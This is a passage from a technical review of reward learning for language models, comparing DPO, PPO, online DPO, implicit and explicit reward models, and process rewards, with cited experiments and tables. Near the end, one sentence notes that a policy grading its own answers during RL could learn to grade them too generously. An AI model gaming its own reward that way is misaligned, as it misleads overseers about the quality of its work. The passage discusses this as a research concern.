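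One argument that a learned reward adds no information rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If someone computes B from A without consulting anything else, B cannot contain more information about the world than A does. Training a reward model on preference pairs is a computation of this kind, so the model cannot contain more information about the annotators' preferences than the pairs do. Sampling answers from the policy adds none either, because no annotator sees those answers and the reward model scores them using only what it has already learned. The same applies to a reward learned from demonstrations.

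This argument leaves out pretraining. A reward model usually starts as a pretrained network, so its scores also depend on what that network learned earlier. That gives it no advantage if the policy starts from the same network, as in the experiments by Swamy and colleagues. But Bou and colleagues got their best results with judges much larger than the policy, and those judges may have started with more information about the task. Part of the policy's improvement could then come from that information, which likelihood training on the demonstrations could not supply.

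### Two routes to one policy

In preference learning, developers can fit the policy directly to preference pairs, using log π(y|x) as the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. Alternatively, they can fit a reward model to the same pairs, then use RL to find the policy with the highest reward plus entropy. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same reward functions, training finds the exact optimum at every step, that optimum is unique, and there is no reference model.

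Fitting a reward model and training the policy directly minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so the fitted reward must be log π̂(y|x), where π̂ is the policy that direct training produces. With an entropy bonus, the best policy for a reward *r* gives each answer a probability proportional to e^*r*. Since e^(log π̂) = π̂, RL on the fitted reward recovers π̂.

The theorem holds for any number of pairs, however poorly they cover the possible answers. A similar theorem applies when there is a reference model, in which case the two-stage route is ordinary RLHF and the direct route is DPO. This version also requires that the policy network can represent the best policies that training could find if the network had no limits.

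### Why a model's own answers cancel out

For demonstrations, the equivalence needs fewer assumptions. SPIN and IRFT raise the log-probability of demonstrated answers and lower that of the model's own answers. If the loss is linear, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)\big]$$

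The first term is the SFT update. The second is always zero:

$$\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The reference model contributes no gradient either, because training doesn't change it. In RL terms, the second term rewards every answer equally, so its expected policy gradient is zero. Linear SPIN with fresh samples therefore has the same expected gradient as SFT, for any network and any dataset.

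Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Raising the logit of the first answer increases its log-probability at a rate of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and lowers the second's at a rate of 0.8. The average rate over the model's own samples is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If the samples instead come from an earlier version of the model that gave each answer a probability of 0.5, the average is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.3. The update subtracts this average, so the stale samples add 0.3 to the push towards the first answer.

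That push can carry the model past the demonstrators. If they also use the first answer 80% of the time, SFT would no longer change the model, but the stale samples would still push it with a strength of 0.3. In this example, the push stays at 0.3 until the model writes new answers, however far the policy moves.

Li and colleagues derive the IRFT gradient in this linear form, with fresh samples, so in theory it equals the SFT gradient. But their algorithm reuses each batch of answers for many training steps, so the answers become stale as the model changes. This staleness is one of the few differences between IRFT and SFT.

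The curved loss gives less weight to pairs that the model already separates, so the samples no longer cancel. In the two-answer example, suppose the samples are fresh and the reference model stays fixed at 50% for each answer. Training then settles where the policy's odds, raised to the power 1 + β, equal the demonstrators' odds. If demonstrators give the first answer 80% of the time, their odds are 4 to 1. With β = 1, the policy's odds are 2 to 1, so it gives the first answer 67% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so 78% of the time. The curved loss keeps the policy closer to the reference model, which may prevent overfitting but doesn't require a reward that captures quality.

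A reward can also change the result if something restricts it, such as a cap or a network that can represent only some rewards. IRFT has neither restriction, though RFT's separate reward network may act as one. Finally, sampling adds noise to training, because the samples' effects cancel on average but not exactly in each batch. IRFT's gains over SFT must therefore come from stale samples, the curved loss or chance. The benchmark results don't show which, since sampling more often had no consistent effect.

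### The same data with different results

The equivalence theorems don't match what happens in preference training. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. After SFT on about 117,000 examples, they used roughly 93,000 preference pairs in two ways. Offline, they ran DPO directly on the pairs. Online, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT model. They then sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst as a new pair. Both methods used the same optimiser and settings.

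GPT-4o judged summaries of 600 posts and preferred those from online training. Online training kept a lead of roughly 10 to 12 percentage points when the team repeated the comparison with smaller fractions of the preference data. Adding a round of online training after offline DPO also worked better than a second pass of DPO over the original pairs. The extra online round also improved an objective that combines the likelihood of the data with a KL penalty, so the result doesn't depend only on GPT-4o's judgments.

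"Online" is a loose description here. The policy generated all its summaries in one batch before training on them, so they became stale as training went on.

### Explanations that fall short

Swamy and colleagues consider six explanations of why online methods outperform offline ones. Tang and colleagues had concluded from earlier experiments that fresh samples are valuable in themselves. Swamy's team see no mechanism for this, because a reward model trained on the old preference pairs labels all the new samples. In principle, one could compute the best policy from that reward model without sampling from any policy.

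Offline methods may also fail to keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO's loss covers only the answers in the dataset, so the policy can drift on answers outside it. This drift probably contributes to the gap, but adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO has not fully closed it. SimPO, which uses no reference model, also performs well on several benchmarks.

Extra samples could make the best policy easier to find even if they contain no new information, just as filling in more squares of a Sudoku makes it easier to solve without changing the solution. If this explained their benefit, adding more samples should help further. But adding posts from the SFT dataset, which nearly tripled the amount of online training data, barely raised the win rate.

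Online training still improved the offline DPO policy when the reward model was trained only on a narrower dataset, in which the SFT model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the better one in each pair. The team built this dataset because the original preference pairs came from many different models, which left another possible explanation for the gains, that reward models make better use of varied data.

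Others have suggested that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. To test this, the team compared three kinds of reward trained on the same pairs: a separate reward model, the policy's log-probability, and DPO's log-ratio. The separate model was best at choosing among new summaries, and DPO's log-ratio was worst. The three ranked in the same order on held-out pairs from the original dataset. Because the separate model already had its advantage on familiar data, better generalisation doesn't explain it.

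### Easier to check than to produce

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that, on many tasks, judging an answer is easier than producing one (the generation-verification gap). In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy has to choose the right turn in every cell.

Language models face a similar problem because they choose one token at a time. The logit for a token *a* after text *s* has to reflect the rewards of every answer that could follow:

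$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\text{ beginning with }s,a}e^{r(x,y)}$$

Suppose an answer can begin with "The", leading to two possible endings with rewards of 2 and 0, or with "A", leading to three endings with rewards of 1 each. The value of "The" is log(e² + 1) = 2.13, and the value of "A" is log(3e) = 2.10, so the best policy under an entropy bonus chooses "The" about 51% of the time. A reward model only has to score the five finished answers, but the policy has to learn their combined effect to choose its first word. This is why Swamy and colleagues think that policies and rewards aren't equally easy to learn, even though each can be converted into the other on paper. Computing a reward from a policy only requires taking a logarithm, while finding the best policy for a reward requires RL.

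This explanation is about ease of learning and is consistent with the information argument. Enough preference pairs would determine both the reward and the best policy. With a limited number, a network may learn the simpler reward accurately but still get the policy wrong. RL then uses computation, instead of more data, to find the policy from the reward.

One difficulty is that the reward model and the policy are networks of the same size. They can represent about equally many functions, so classical learning theory predicts that they need about the same amount of data. Swamy and colleagues reply that neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. This reply is the least secure step in their argument, because they list several possible reasons for the tendency without settling on one.

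If the step holds, learning a reward first narrows the search to policies that are best for some simple reward. The two-stage route then provably finds the most likely policy in this smaller set, provided that the policy network can represent the best policy for the learned reward and that the chosen policy's own implicit reward is simple. Direct training could do equally well if it searched only this set, but nobody knows how to restrict it this way without learning a reward first.

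### Trying to remove the gap

Swamy and colleagues varied the size of the reward model to test whether summaries are easier to judge than to write. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one was no better. They then looked for tasks where judging an output should be no easier than producing it, so that online training should have no benefit.

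First they shortened the summaries to two words, so that choosing a token required almost no planning. Online training improved the offline DPO policy by only about 1 percentage point. They then returned to full summaries but ranked them by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference summary appears in the right order. A reward model can predict this score accurately only if it encodes the reference, and a policy that encoded the reference could output it directly. Online training did not improve the score, but another pass of offline DPO did, so there was still room for improvement.

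Both results fit the hypothesis, but the ROUGE-L result has a simpler explanation. A reward that depends on an unseen reference is hard to learn, and a policy trained on a poor reward model shouldn't improve, whatever made the reward model poor. The two-word test changed more than summary length, because it also used a new dataset, with GPT-4o writing the summaries as well as judging them.

The experiment with narrow data also somewhat supports the idea that fresh samples matter. When all the offline pairs came from the SFT model, a round of online training starting from that model only matched offline DPO. Online training helped once the policy had changed and written new summaries. But fresh samples are not enough on their own, because the policy also wrote new answers in the two-word and ROUGE-L experiments and gained almost nothing.

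The hypothesis implies that the lead of online methods should vanish with unlimited data. The lead did not shrink at any dataset size the team tried. They infer that the available data fall far short of what a policy would need to learn the task directly, which leaves this prediction untested.

### How much less data a reward might need

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, calculate the difference for a simple task. A model writes two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only *k* of *d* features. The reward model can look for those few features. A DPO policy must also learn how the first token affects what can follow, which may involve all *d* features. With *n* preference pairs, the errors in the learned rewards shrink roughly as

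$$\text{reward model: }\frac{k\log d}{n},\qquad \text{DPO policy: }\frac{d}{n}$$

If only 10 of 1,000 features matter, the numerators are about 69 and 1,000. Ignoring constants, DPO would need about 14 times as much data for the same accuracy.

The reward model's rate comes from a method that limits how many features it may use, which generally requires searching an impractical number of combinations. For a computationally efficient method, Shi and colleagues prove only that the error shrinks as √(k log d/n). This weaker guarantee gives the reward model no advantage at the sample sizes where they prove that DPO cannot beat *d*/*n*. The theorem therefore shows that a reward can be easier to learn in principle, but not that ordinary training benefits from this.

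Experiments with GPT-2 Large suggest that a learned reward sometimes adds something to likelihood training. With 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs about safety and general quality, a separate reward model came to outperform DPO's implicit reward as the amount of data fell. But in theory, DPO should do better in some cases, such as when the policy network can represent the best policy and the reward network cannot represent the true reward, because learning a reward first then loses something that direct training would keep.

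### Checking without being able to produce

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove that a policy's implicit reward can rank answers accurately even when the policy rarely generates correct ones. They therefore dispute the part of the explanation that says DPO's reward is hard to learn because generating is hard. An implicit reward depends on how much training has changed an answer's probability, not on how high that probability is. Suppose a model produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts, and training makes each correct answer ten times as likely while leaving wrong answers almost unchanged. The implicit reward now ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, but the model still succeeds only once in 100 million attempts.

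They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model learned from pairs of valid and invalid routes. Its implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly better than the 98.0% for a separate reward model. However, the policy never generated a valid route.

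Razin and colleagues think implicit rewards do worse on other data because they depend too much on exact wording. Making one answer more probable doesn't necessarily make a paraphrase more probable, and can even make it less probable. A separate reward model scores the network's internal representation of the whole answer, and paraphrases tend to have similar representations.

This challenges Swamy and colleagues' explanation of their results on held-out pairs, which attributed the lower accuracy of policy-based rewards to the difficulty of generation. It challenges their claim about policies less, because the Hamiltonian-cycle model could check routes almost perfectly but could not write one, which is the kind of gap they describe. Such a gap could make it worthwhile to learn a reward first, even if it doesn't explain why implicit rewards are less accurate.

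### When demonstrations are the only data

Swamy and colleagues expect the same explanation to hold for demonstrations and cite SPIN, Wulfmeier and colleagues' value penalty and Sun and van der Schaar's learned rewards as support. The case is weaker for demonstrations because telling them from model output is a different task from modeling human preferences. That task may be simple at first, but once the policy is nearly as good as the demonstrators, it requires detailed knowledge of their habits, which may be as hard to learn as imitating them.

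*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a paper on robots, restates a theorem with a similar limitation. When experts solve a task in different ways, the error of a policy that imitates them shrinks no faster than 1/√*n*, where *n* is the amount of data. The error of a learned verifier shrinks roughly as 1/*n*. With 100 times as much data, the verifier's error could fall to a hundredth of its original size, but the imitator's only to a tenth. However, the verifier in this theorem learns from reward values recorded with the experts' actions. Ordinary demonstrations lack these values, so the faster rate doesn't automatically apply to them.

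The three tasks with known answers in the experiments by Bou and colleagues offer a rough test of the hypothesis.

| Task | Is checking easier than producing? | Did RAL's best judge beat SFT? |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | Much easier: evaluate one expression instead of searching for one | Yes |
| Multiplication | Only for rough checks, such as the last digit or approximate size | Yes |
| SMILES-to-formula | Hardly: both require counting the atoms | No |

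Countdown-Code fits the hypothesis, but SMILES-to-formula fits only partly. A small gap would explain why the judge gave no advantage, but not why SFT did so much better. The judge's mistakes can't be the main reason for that either, because RL with an exact checker did even worse than RAL.

The multiplication result is harder to explain, because confirming an exact product takes about as much work as calculating it, and the judge had to do this without writing out any steps. RAL probably led by so much because the policy was free to reason. Across these tasks, whether writing out steps helps seems to be a better predictor of the winner than the difference in difficulty between producing an answer and checking it.

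RARO's results separate the two factors somewhat better, since Cai and colleagues also trained a reasoning policy without a judge. The judge accounted for nearly all the gain on Countdown but made a much smaller difference on general mathematics problems. This fits the hypothesis if checking saves more work on Countdown. But Countdown puzzles often have several solutions, and RL without a judge rewarded the policy only for making one demonstrated solution more likely, while a judge can accept the others too.

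### Good judges and reachable answers

Even when answers are easier to check than to produce, training may not be able to take advantage of the difference. Summarising earlier work by Song and colleagues, *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) identifies two further requirements for a model that learns from its own answers. It needs a good enough verifier and good enough coverage, meaning that it sometimes produces the answers it needs to learn from.

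Results from 2026 differ on how good the verifier must be. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used a reward model to filter training data for a 36-billion-parameter software agent. When used as an agent, the reward model solved 43% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks. The larger agent solved 48.0% before training on the filtered data and 50.6% after. A model can therefore help train one that is better than itself at the task, though the gain was small and the reward model had reference information about each problem.

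*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found no such benefit when the reward model and the policy were the same size. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model to evaluate its own answers barely improved its judgement, and using it as a reward model did not improve the policy. The same training raised a 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy by 10%. The small model's result is hard to reconcile with the summarisation experiments, where a reward model no larger than the policy worked well. Good summaries may be easier for a small model to recognise than correct mathematics.

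Larger models may also be able to exploit the gap more fully. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trains a model using pairwise comparisons of its answers, on tasks that programs cannot check. The trained model's win rate over its starting point rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. This matches the paper's prediction, which was based on earlier evidence that the gap grows with model size. The comparison is only with the starting model, so it doesn't show how much SFT on good answers would have achieved.

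Even with a perfect verifier, RL can fail if the model too rarely produces a correct answer to reward. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) used RL to teach models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding only the complete line, which is trivial to check. A Qwen2-7B model that already produced the line about 3.5% of the time made no progress for roughly 40 steps, then learned to produce it reliably. Qwen3-1.7B, which produced it about 0.5% of the time, never learned. At that rate, a model needs about 140 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. RL with a perfect checker would probably fail on Hamiltonian cycles for the same reason.

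SFT doesn't have this problem, because the demonstration supplies the answer. RL succeeded quickly after Clay and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that included the quotation. They also report that RL can teach behaviour the model almost never shows if the reward gives accurate credit for partial progress, such as getting closer to the target wording. A learned judge could give such credit if it ranks wrong answers correctly.

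RL with a verifier may add little after thorough SFT. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built 1,877 synthetic problems about diagnosing failures in GPUs and model training, and scored answers with a program that gives partial credit. Adding 60 steps of GRPO after SFT raised the score by 0.22 points on familiar types of problem (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51) and by 0.33 points on unfamiliar ones (0.02 to 0.68). Most of the remaining errors were the same in every sample, so GRPO had few better answers to reinforce. A longer run or a higher learning rate might have produced larger gains.

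## Separate or implicit rewards in preference learning and reinforcement learning

Preference learning and RL both use some kind of reward. Researchers disagree about whether that reward needs a separate network, as in the classic recipe with PPO, or whether the log-ratio between the policy and a reference model is enough, as in DPO.

DPO needs only one loss and a fixed set of pairs. PPO has to generate and score answers throughout training, usually with a value network that predicts future reward. Rafailov and colleagues also found that DPO optimised better. They trained GPT-2 to write positive continuations of film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence from the reference model, even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores. Because PPO had the true reward in that case, its problem was the optimisation. On Reddit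 posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%.

The main argument for a separate reward model, made in *DDO-RM* (2026), is that developers can reuse it to score newly generated answers. A DPO policy can also score new answers, because its log-ratio is defined for any text. The choice therefore depends partly on which reward is more accurate on answers unlike its training data, a question that Rafailov and colleagues left open.

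### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward on the same preference pairs. They used three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and three datasets: Anthropic-HH, UltraFeedback and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. They tested each reward on held-out pairs from its training dataset and on five other datasets. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over the three models.

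| Training data | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0 | 77.7 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| Anthropic-HH | 72.3 | 71.6 | 63.1 | 66.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8 | 80.5 | 65.4 | 67.9 |

Lin and colleagues found that the implicit and explicit rewards were about equally accurate on familiar data, but the explicit reward was more accurate in more than 90% of the comparisons on other datasets. Across all their tests on unfamiliar data, the implicit reward was less accurate by 3 points on average and by 7 at most. Both rewards' accuracy fell by much more than that on new datasets, although some datasets may have noisier labels.

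They also changed the prompts and the answers separately, using the 2-billion-parameter model. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the answers, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama 3 write new answers, which GPT-4 then compared. The implicit reward did worse in both cases.

One exception was the 2-billion-parameter model trained on Chatbot Arena, which ranked UltraFeedback pairs slightly better with its implicit reward (67.0%, against 66.2% for the explicit reward). Lin and colleagues trained the implicit rewards for two passes over the data and the explicit ones for one, because those settings worked best on familiar data. The extra pass may have made the implicit rewards fit their training data too closely.

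### How a paraphrase misleads an implicit reward

Razin and colleagues blame the implicit reward's sensitivity to exact wording, and their analysis of a single training step shows how it arises. Let *h* be the list of numbers with which the network represents an answer. If training changes only how an explicit reward model computes its score from *h*, one step on a preferred answer *y⁺* and a rejected answer *y⁻* changes the reward of another answer ȳ in proportion to

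$$h_{\bar y}^{\top}\,(h_{y^+}-h_{y^-})$$

Training a separate reward model raises the reward for answers that the model represents similarly to the preferred one, even if they share no words. The change in an implicit reward also depends on which tokens the answers contain.

Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and the only possible answers are "Yes", "Sure", "No" and "Never", each with a probability of 25%. In the training pair, "Yes" is the preferred answer and "No" the rejected one. DPO raises the logit of "Yes" and lowers that of "No", say by 1 each, and leaves the other two unchanged. For the explicit reward model, suppose *h* is a single number: 1 for "Yes", 0.8 for "Sure", −1 for "No" and −0.8 for "Never".

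| Answer | Probability after DPO | Implicit reward (β = 1) | Change in explicit reward, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.53 | 0.76 | 2.0 |
| Sure | 0.20 | −0.24 | 1.6 |
| No | 0.07 | −1.24 | −2.0 |
| Never | 0.20 | −0.24 | −1.6 |

The implicit reward gives "Sure" and "Never" the same score, although they mean opposite things. Razin and colleagues prove that this always happens with one-token answers if the network's internal representations stay fixed. The implicit reward's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at 50% however long training lasts.

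An implicit reward model's accuracy can fall below 50% with longer answers. Suppose the model is trained to prefer "Yes, absolutely" to "No, never". It represents "Sure," much like "Yes,", so training makes "absolutely" more likely after both and takes probability away from "definitely". It also represents "Nope," much like "No,", so "never" becomes less likely after both, which leaves more probability for "hardly". "Sure, definitely" can therefore lose reward while "Nope, hardly" gains it.

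Razin and colleagues observed this reversal in four small models. They wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit rewards to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked all the original answers correctly. On paraphrases, the explicit rewards were still always right, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time.

They then trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on real preference data. The reworded tests for the models trained on UltraFeedback used paraphrases of the dataset's answers and translations into French and Spanish. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

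| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Reworded or translated answers | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Differently worded mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

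The implicit reward's ten-point lead on mathematics and code shows that explicit rewards don't always generalise better. It also conflicts with one of Lin and colleagues' results. On the reasoning section of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, their 2-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback scored 83.0% with the explicit reward and 71.7% with the implicit one. Razin and colleagues also used RewardBench's mathematics and code questions, so the disagreement probably comes from the models or the training settings.

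Razin and colleagues ruled out two other explanations for the difference. Training the explicit model on the representations of every intermediate token didn't remove the difference, and neither did dropping the reference model from the implicit reward. They also found that explicit rewards separated good and bad answers by a wider margin, relative to the overall spread of rewards. Earlier work showed that wider margins make RL easier, because a policy learns slowly when all its answers score about the same.

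### DPO against PPO

A more accurate reward doesn't guarantee a better policy, so researchers have also compared the policies themselves. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that DPO can favour answers absent from its preference data. In their example, the reference model gives two answers equally often and never gives a third. The only preference pair ranks the first answer above the second. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the second answer has zero probability, so a policy that gives the third answer 90% of the time has the same loss as one that always gives the first. PPO cannot reach that policy, because its KL penalty rules out any answer that the reference model never gives.

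The example depends on that zero probability, but real language models give every possible answer some probability. PPO could therefore end up with the same bad policy if its reward model overrated the third answer, so any advantage for PPO must come from how training proceeds. In a small experiment with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one unseen answer from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such answers unlikely.

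Xu and colleagues report that well-tuned PPO beat DPO in all their experiments, from dialogue to programming. PPO needed large batches, normalised advantages and a reference model updated slowly towards the policy. Their most striking result was in competitive programming, where test cases can supply the reward, so it is weak evidence about learned reward models.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used learned rewards throughout. They trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, with both methods on the same preference data. PPO had a higher average over 11 benchmarks on all five datasets, but its mean lead was only 0.7 points. It led by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, and trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. The choice of dataset mattered much more, since DPO's average ranged from 54.7 to 61.0 across datasets.

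They also varied the reward model that PPO used. "Mixed" in the table means UltraFeedback plus several other preference datasets.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Gain from best-of-N selection | GSM8K after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixed | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
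| 70B, mixed | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

Adding the mixed data raised the smaller reward model's RewardBench score by almost 19 points, yet the policy trained with that reward model was slightly worse. The largest gain from a bigger reward model was in school mathematics. A difference of a few points in ranking accuracy, like the one Lin and colleagues measured, may therefore have little effect on the final policy.

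In the most recent comparison, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K questions using the same code for every method. The RL method was a version of GRPO. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses no reference model. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | GSM8K, 1.5B | MATH, 1.5B | GSM8K, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.2 | not given | 75.8 |
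| Online RL | 58.0 | 26.6 | not tested |
| SFT | 54.4 | 27.0 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 26.5 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 26.7 | 85.8 |

RL led DPO by 8.9 points on GSM8K, but the lead disappeared on MATH, where all the trained models scored within about half a point of each other. Li concludes that the choice of method matters mainly on the task used for training, partly because training teaches the expected answer format. RL took about six times as long as SFT. The rankings also changed with model size, with SimPO going from worst to best. Li did not run RL on the larger models, so its lead over DPO might not hold at 7 billion parameters. A program can check GSM8K answers, so RL's lead there doesn't require a learned reward model.

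In a separate test of 20 versions of the DPO loss, each trained five times, none was significantly better than the original. Changing the loss is therefore unlikely to produce large gains, at least on this task. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO can match or beat DPO on difficult tasks with careful tuning and fresh samples.

### A better scorer or fresher answers

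PPO trains on new answers generated by the model itself and uses an explicit reward that can generalise. Either difference from DPO could explain better results with PPO, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) credits both. Comparing PPO with ordinary DPO cannot separate their effects.

Online DPO applies the DPO loss to new answers that a reward model has ranked, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes. This lets researchers change the reward model while keeping everything else the same. Swamy and colleagues used online DPO on summaries.

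Lin and colleagues did this with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They ran ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback, then two rounds in which the policy wrote eight answers to each prompt in a new set. They scored the answers with an explicit reward model in one version and with the implicit reward of the first DPO policy in the other. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

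| Stage | Implicit reward | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| DPO on the original pairs | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| First round of new answers | 11.0 | 13.6 |
| Second round of new answers | 11.1 | 13.9 |

New answers scored by the implicit reward added about 1 point, and switching to the explicit reward added another 2.7. The switch therefore accounts for nearly three-quarters of the total gain over ordinary DPO. But the explicit reward might have helped much less without new answers to score, and the experiment didn't test this by using the explicit model to relabel the original pairs. The later rounds also used new prompts, which may explain part of the first gain. The results cover one small model and have no error bars.

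The summarisation experiments by Swamy and colleagues support the same conclusion, since a separate reward model was better than either policy-based reward at choosing among new summaries. New answers seem to be most useful when the scorer can judge them well.

### Scoring every token from the final result

Implicit rewards have a practical advantage for long reasoning because they score each token. RL with a verifiable reward usually treats every token in a response alike, so a correct step in a failed solution gets the same penalty as the mistake that caused the failure. A process reward model scores individual steps, but training one normally requires someone to label them.

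Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoid step labels by training a scoring model only on whether final answers are correct. The scoring model π_φ is itself a language model, and its reward for a whole response, r_φ, is the same log-ratio that DPO uses. Training raises σ(r_φ) towards 1 for correct responses and lowers it towards 0 for wrong ones. Since a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, the reward divides into a score for each one:

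$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The scores up to any point also add up to a kind of forecast:

$$\sum_{i\le t} r_i=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{\le t})}\left[e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}\right]$$

The right-hand side averages over all the ways the reference model might finish the response. Suppose β is 1, correct responses have a total reward of 1, and wrong ones have −1. If the reference model would succeed half the time from some point in a solution, the scores so far add up to 0.43. A step that raises its chance of success to 90% brings the sum to 0.91, so that step scores 0.48. A mistake that instead cuts the chance to 10% brings the sum to −0.51, so it scores −0.94.

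This identity holds for any two language models, so it doesn't guarantee useful step scores. Their usefulness is limited by how well the scoring model recognises correct responses. Razin and colleagues note that both kinds of reward can score partial answers, but tested only complete ones. It is therefore unclear how much sensitivity to wording affects step scores.

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025) introduces PRIME, a method that uses these scores in RL. The policy and the scoring model both start as copies of the SFT model. In each training step, the policy writes several solutions to each problem, and a program marks the final answers. The scoring model assigns a reward to every token, then trains on the same solutions and marks. Finally, the policy trains on the token rewards combined with the marks, each compared with those of the other solutions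 to the same problem.

PRIME reached the same training reward as RL that rewarded only final results in about 40% as many training steps. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it raised average accuracy on mathematics and coding benchmarks by about 15 points over the SFT model. That gain includes whatever RL on final results alone would have achieved. Updating the scoring model was important because a fixed one became less accurate as the policy changed, as the frozen judges in adversarial training did.

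The method still needs a program or another source to grade final answers, so its main benefit is faster learning on tasks that already have a checker. It is also more complex than DPO, because its log-ratio reward comes from a separate network that developers have to train and keep in memory alongside the policy and the reference model.

### Rewards in published pipelines

Developers' own reports from 2025 and 2026 describe several sources of reward, often within one training run.

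| Model | Source of reward in preference learning and RL |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Rules for reasoning tasks; separate helpfulness and safety models for general requests |
| Qwen3 (2025) | Rules; a model that compares answers with a reference; a separate model trained on human preferences |
| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | DPO's implicit reward for preference pairs; then programs for mathematics, code and precise instructions, and a judge model for chat |
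| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | The policy's own grading against rubrics on tasks that are hard to verify |
| Mellum 2 (2026) | Programs, with a language model grading free-form answers |

Of the five models, only DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 used separate reward models trained on preferences, but Olmo 3 still needed a judge for chat during RL, where the policy keeps producing new answers. Five models are too few to establish a trend, and many leading developers don't publish their methods.

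DeepSeek-V4's reward is neither clearly separate nor clearly implicit, because it comes from the policy's judgement of an answer, not from the answer's probability. Razin and colleagues tested a simpler version, in which a language model is asked whether an answer is good and the probability of "Yes" is the score. It generalised similarly to other explicit rewards, so a reward may be able to share the policy's network without becoming as sensitive to wording as implicit rewards are. However, their test used fixed preference data, and a policy that grades its own answers during RL could learn to grade them too generously.

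## What reward learning costs and whether it helps alongside other stages

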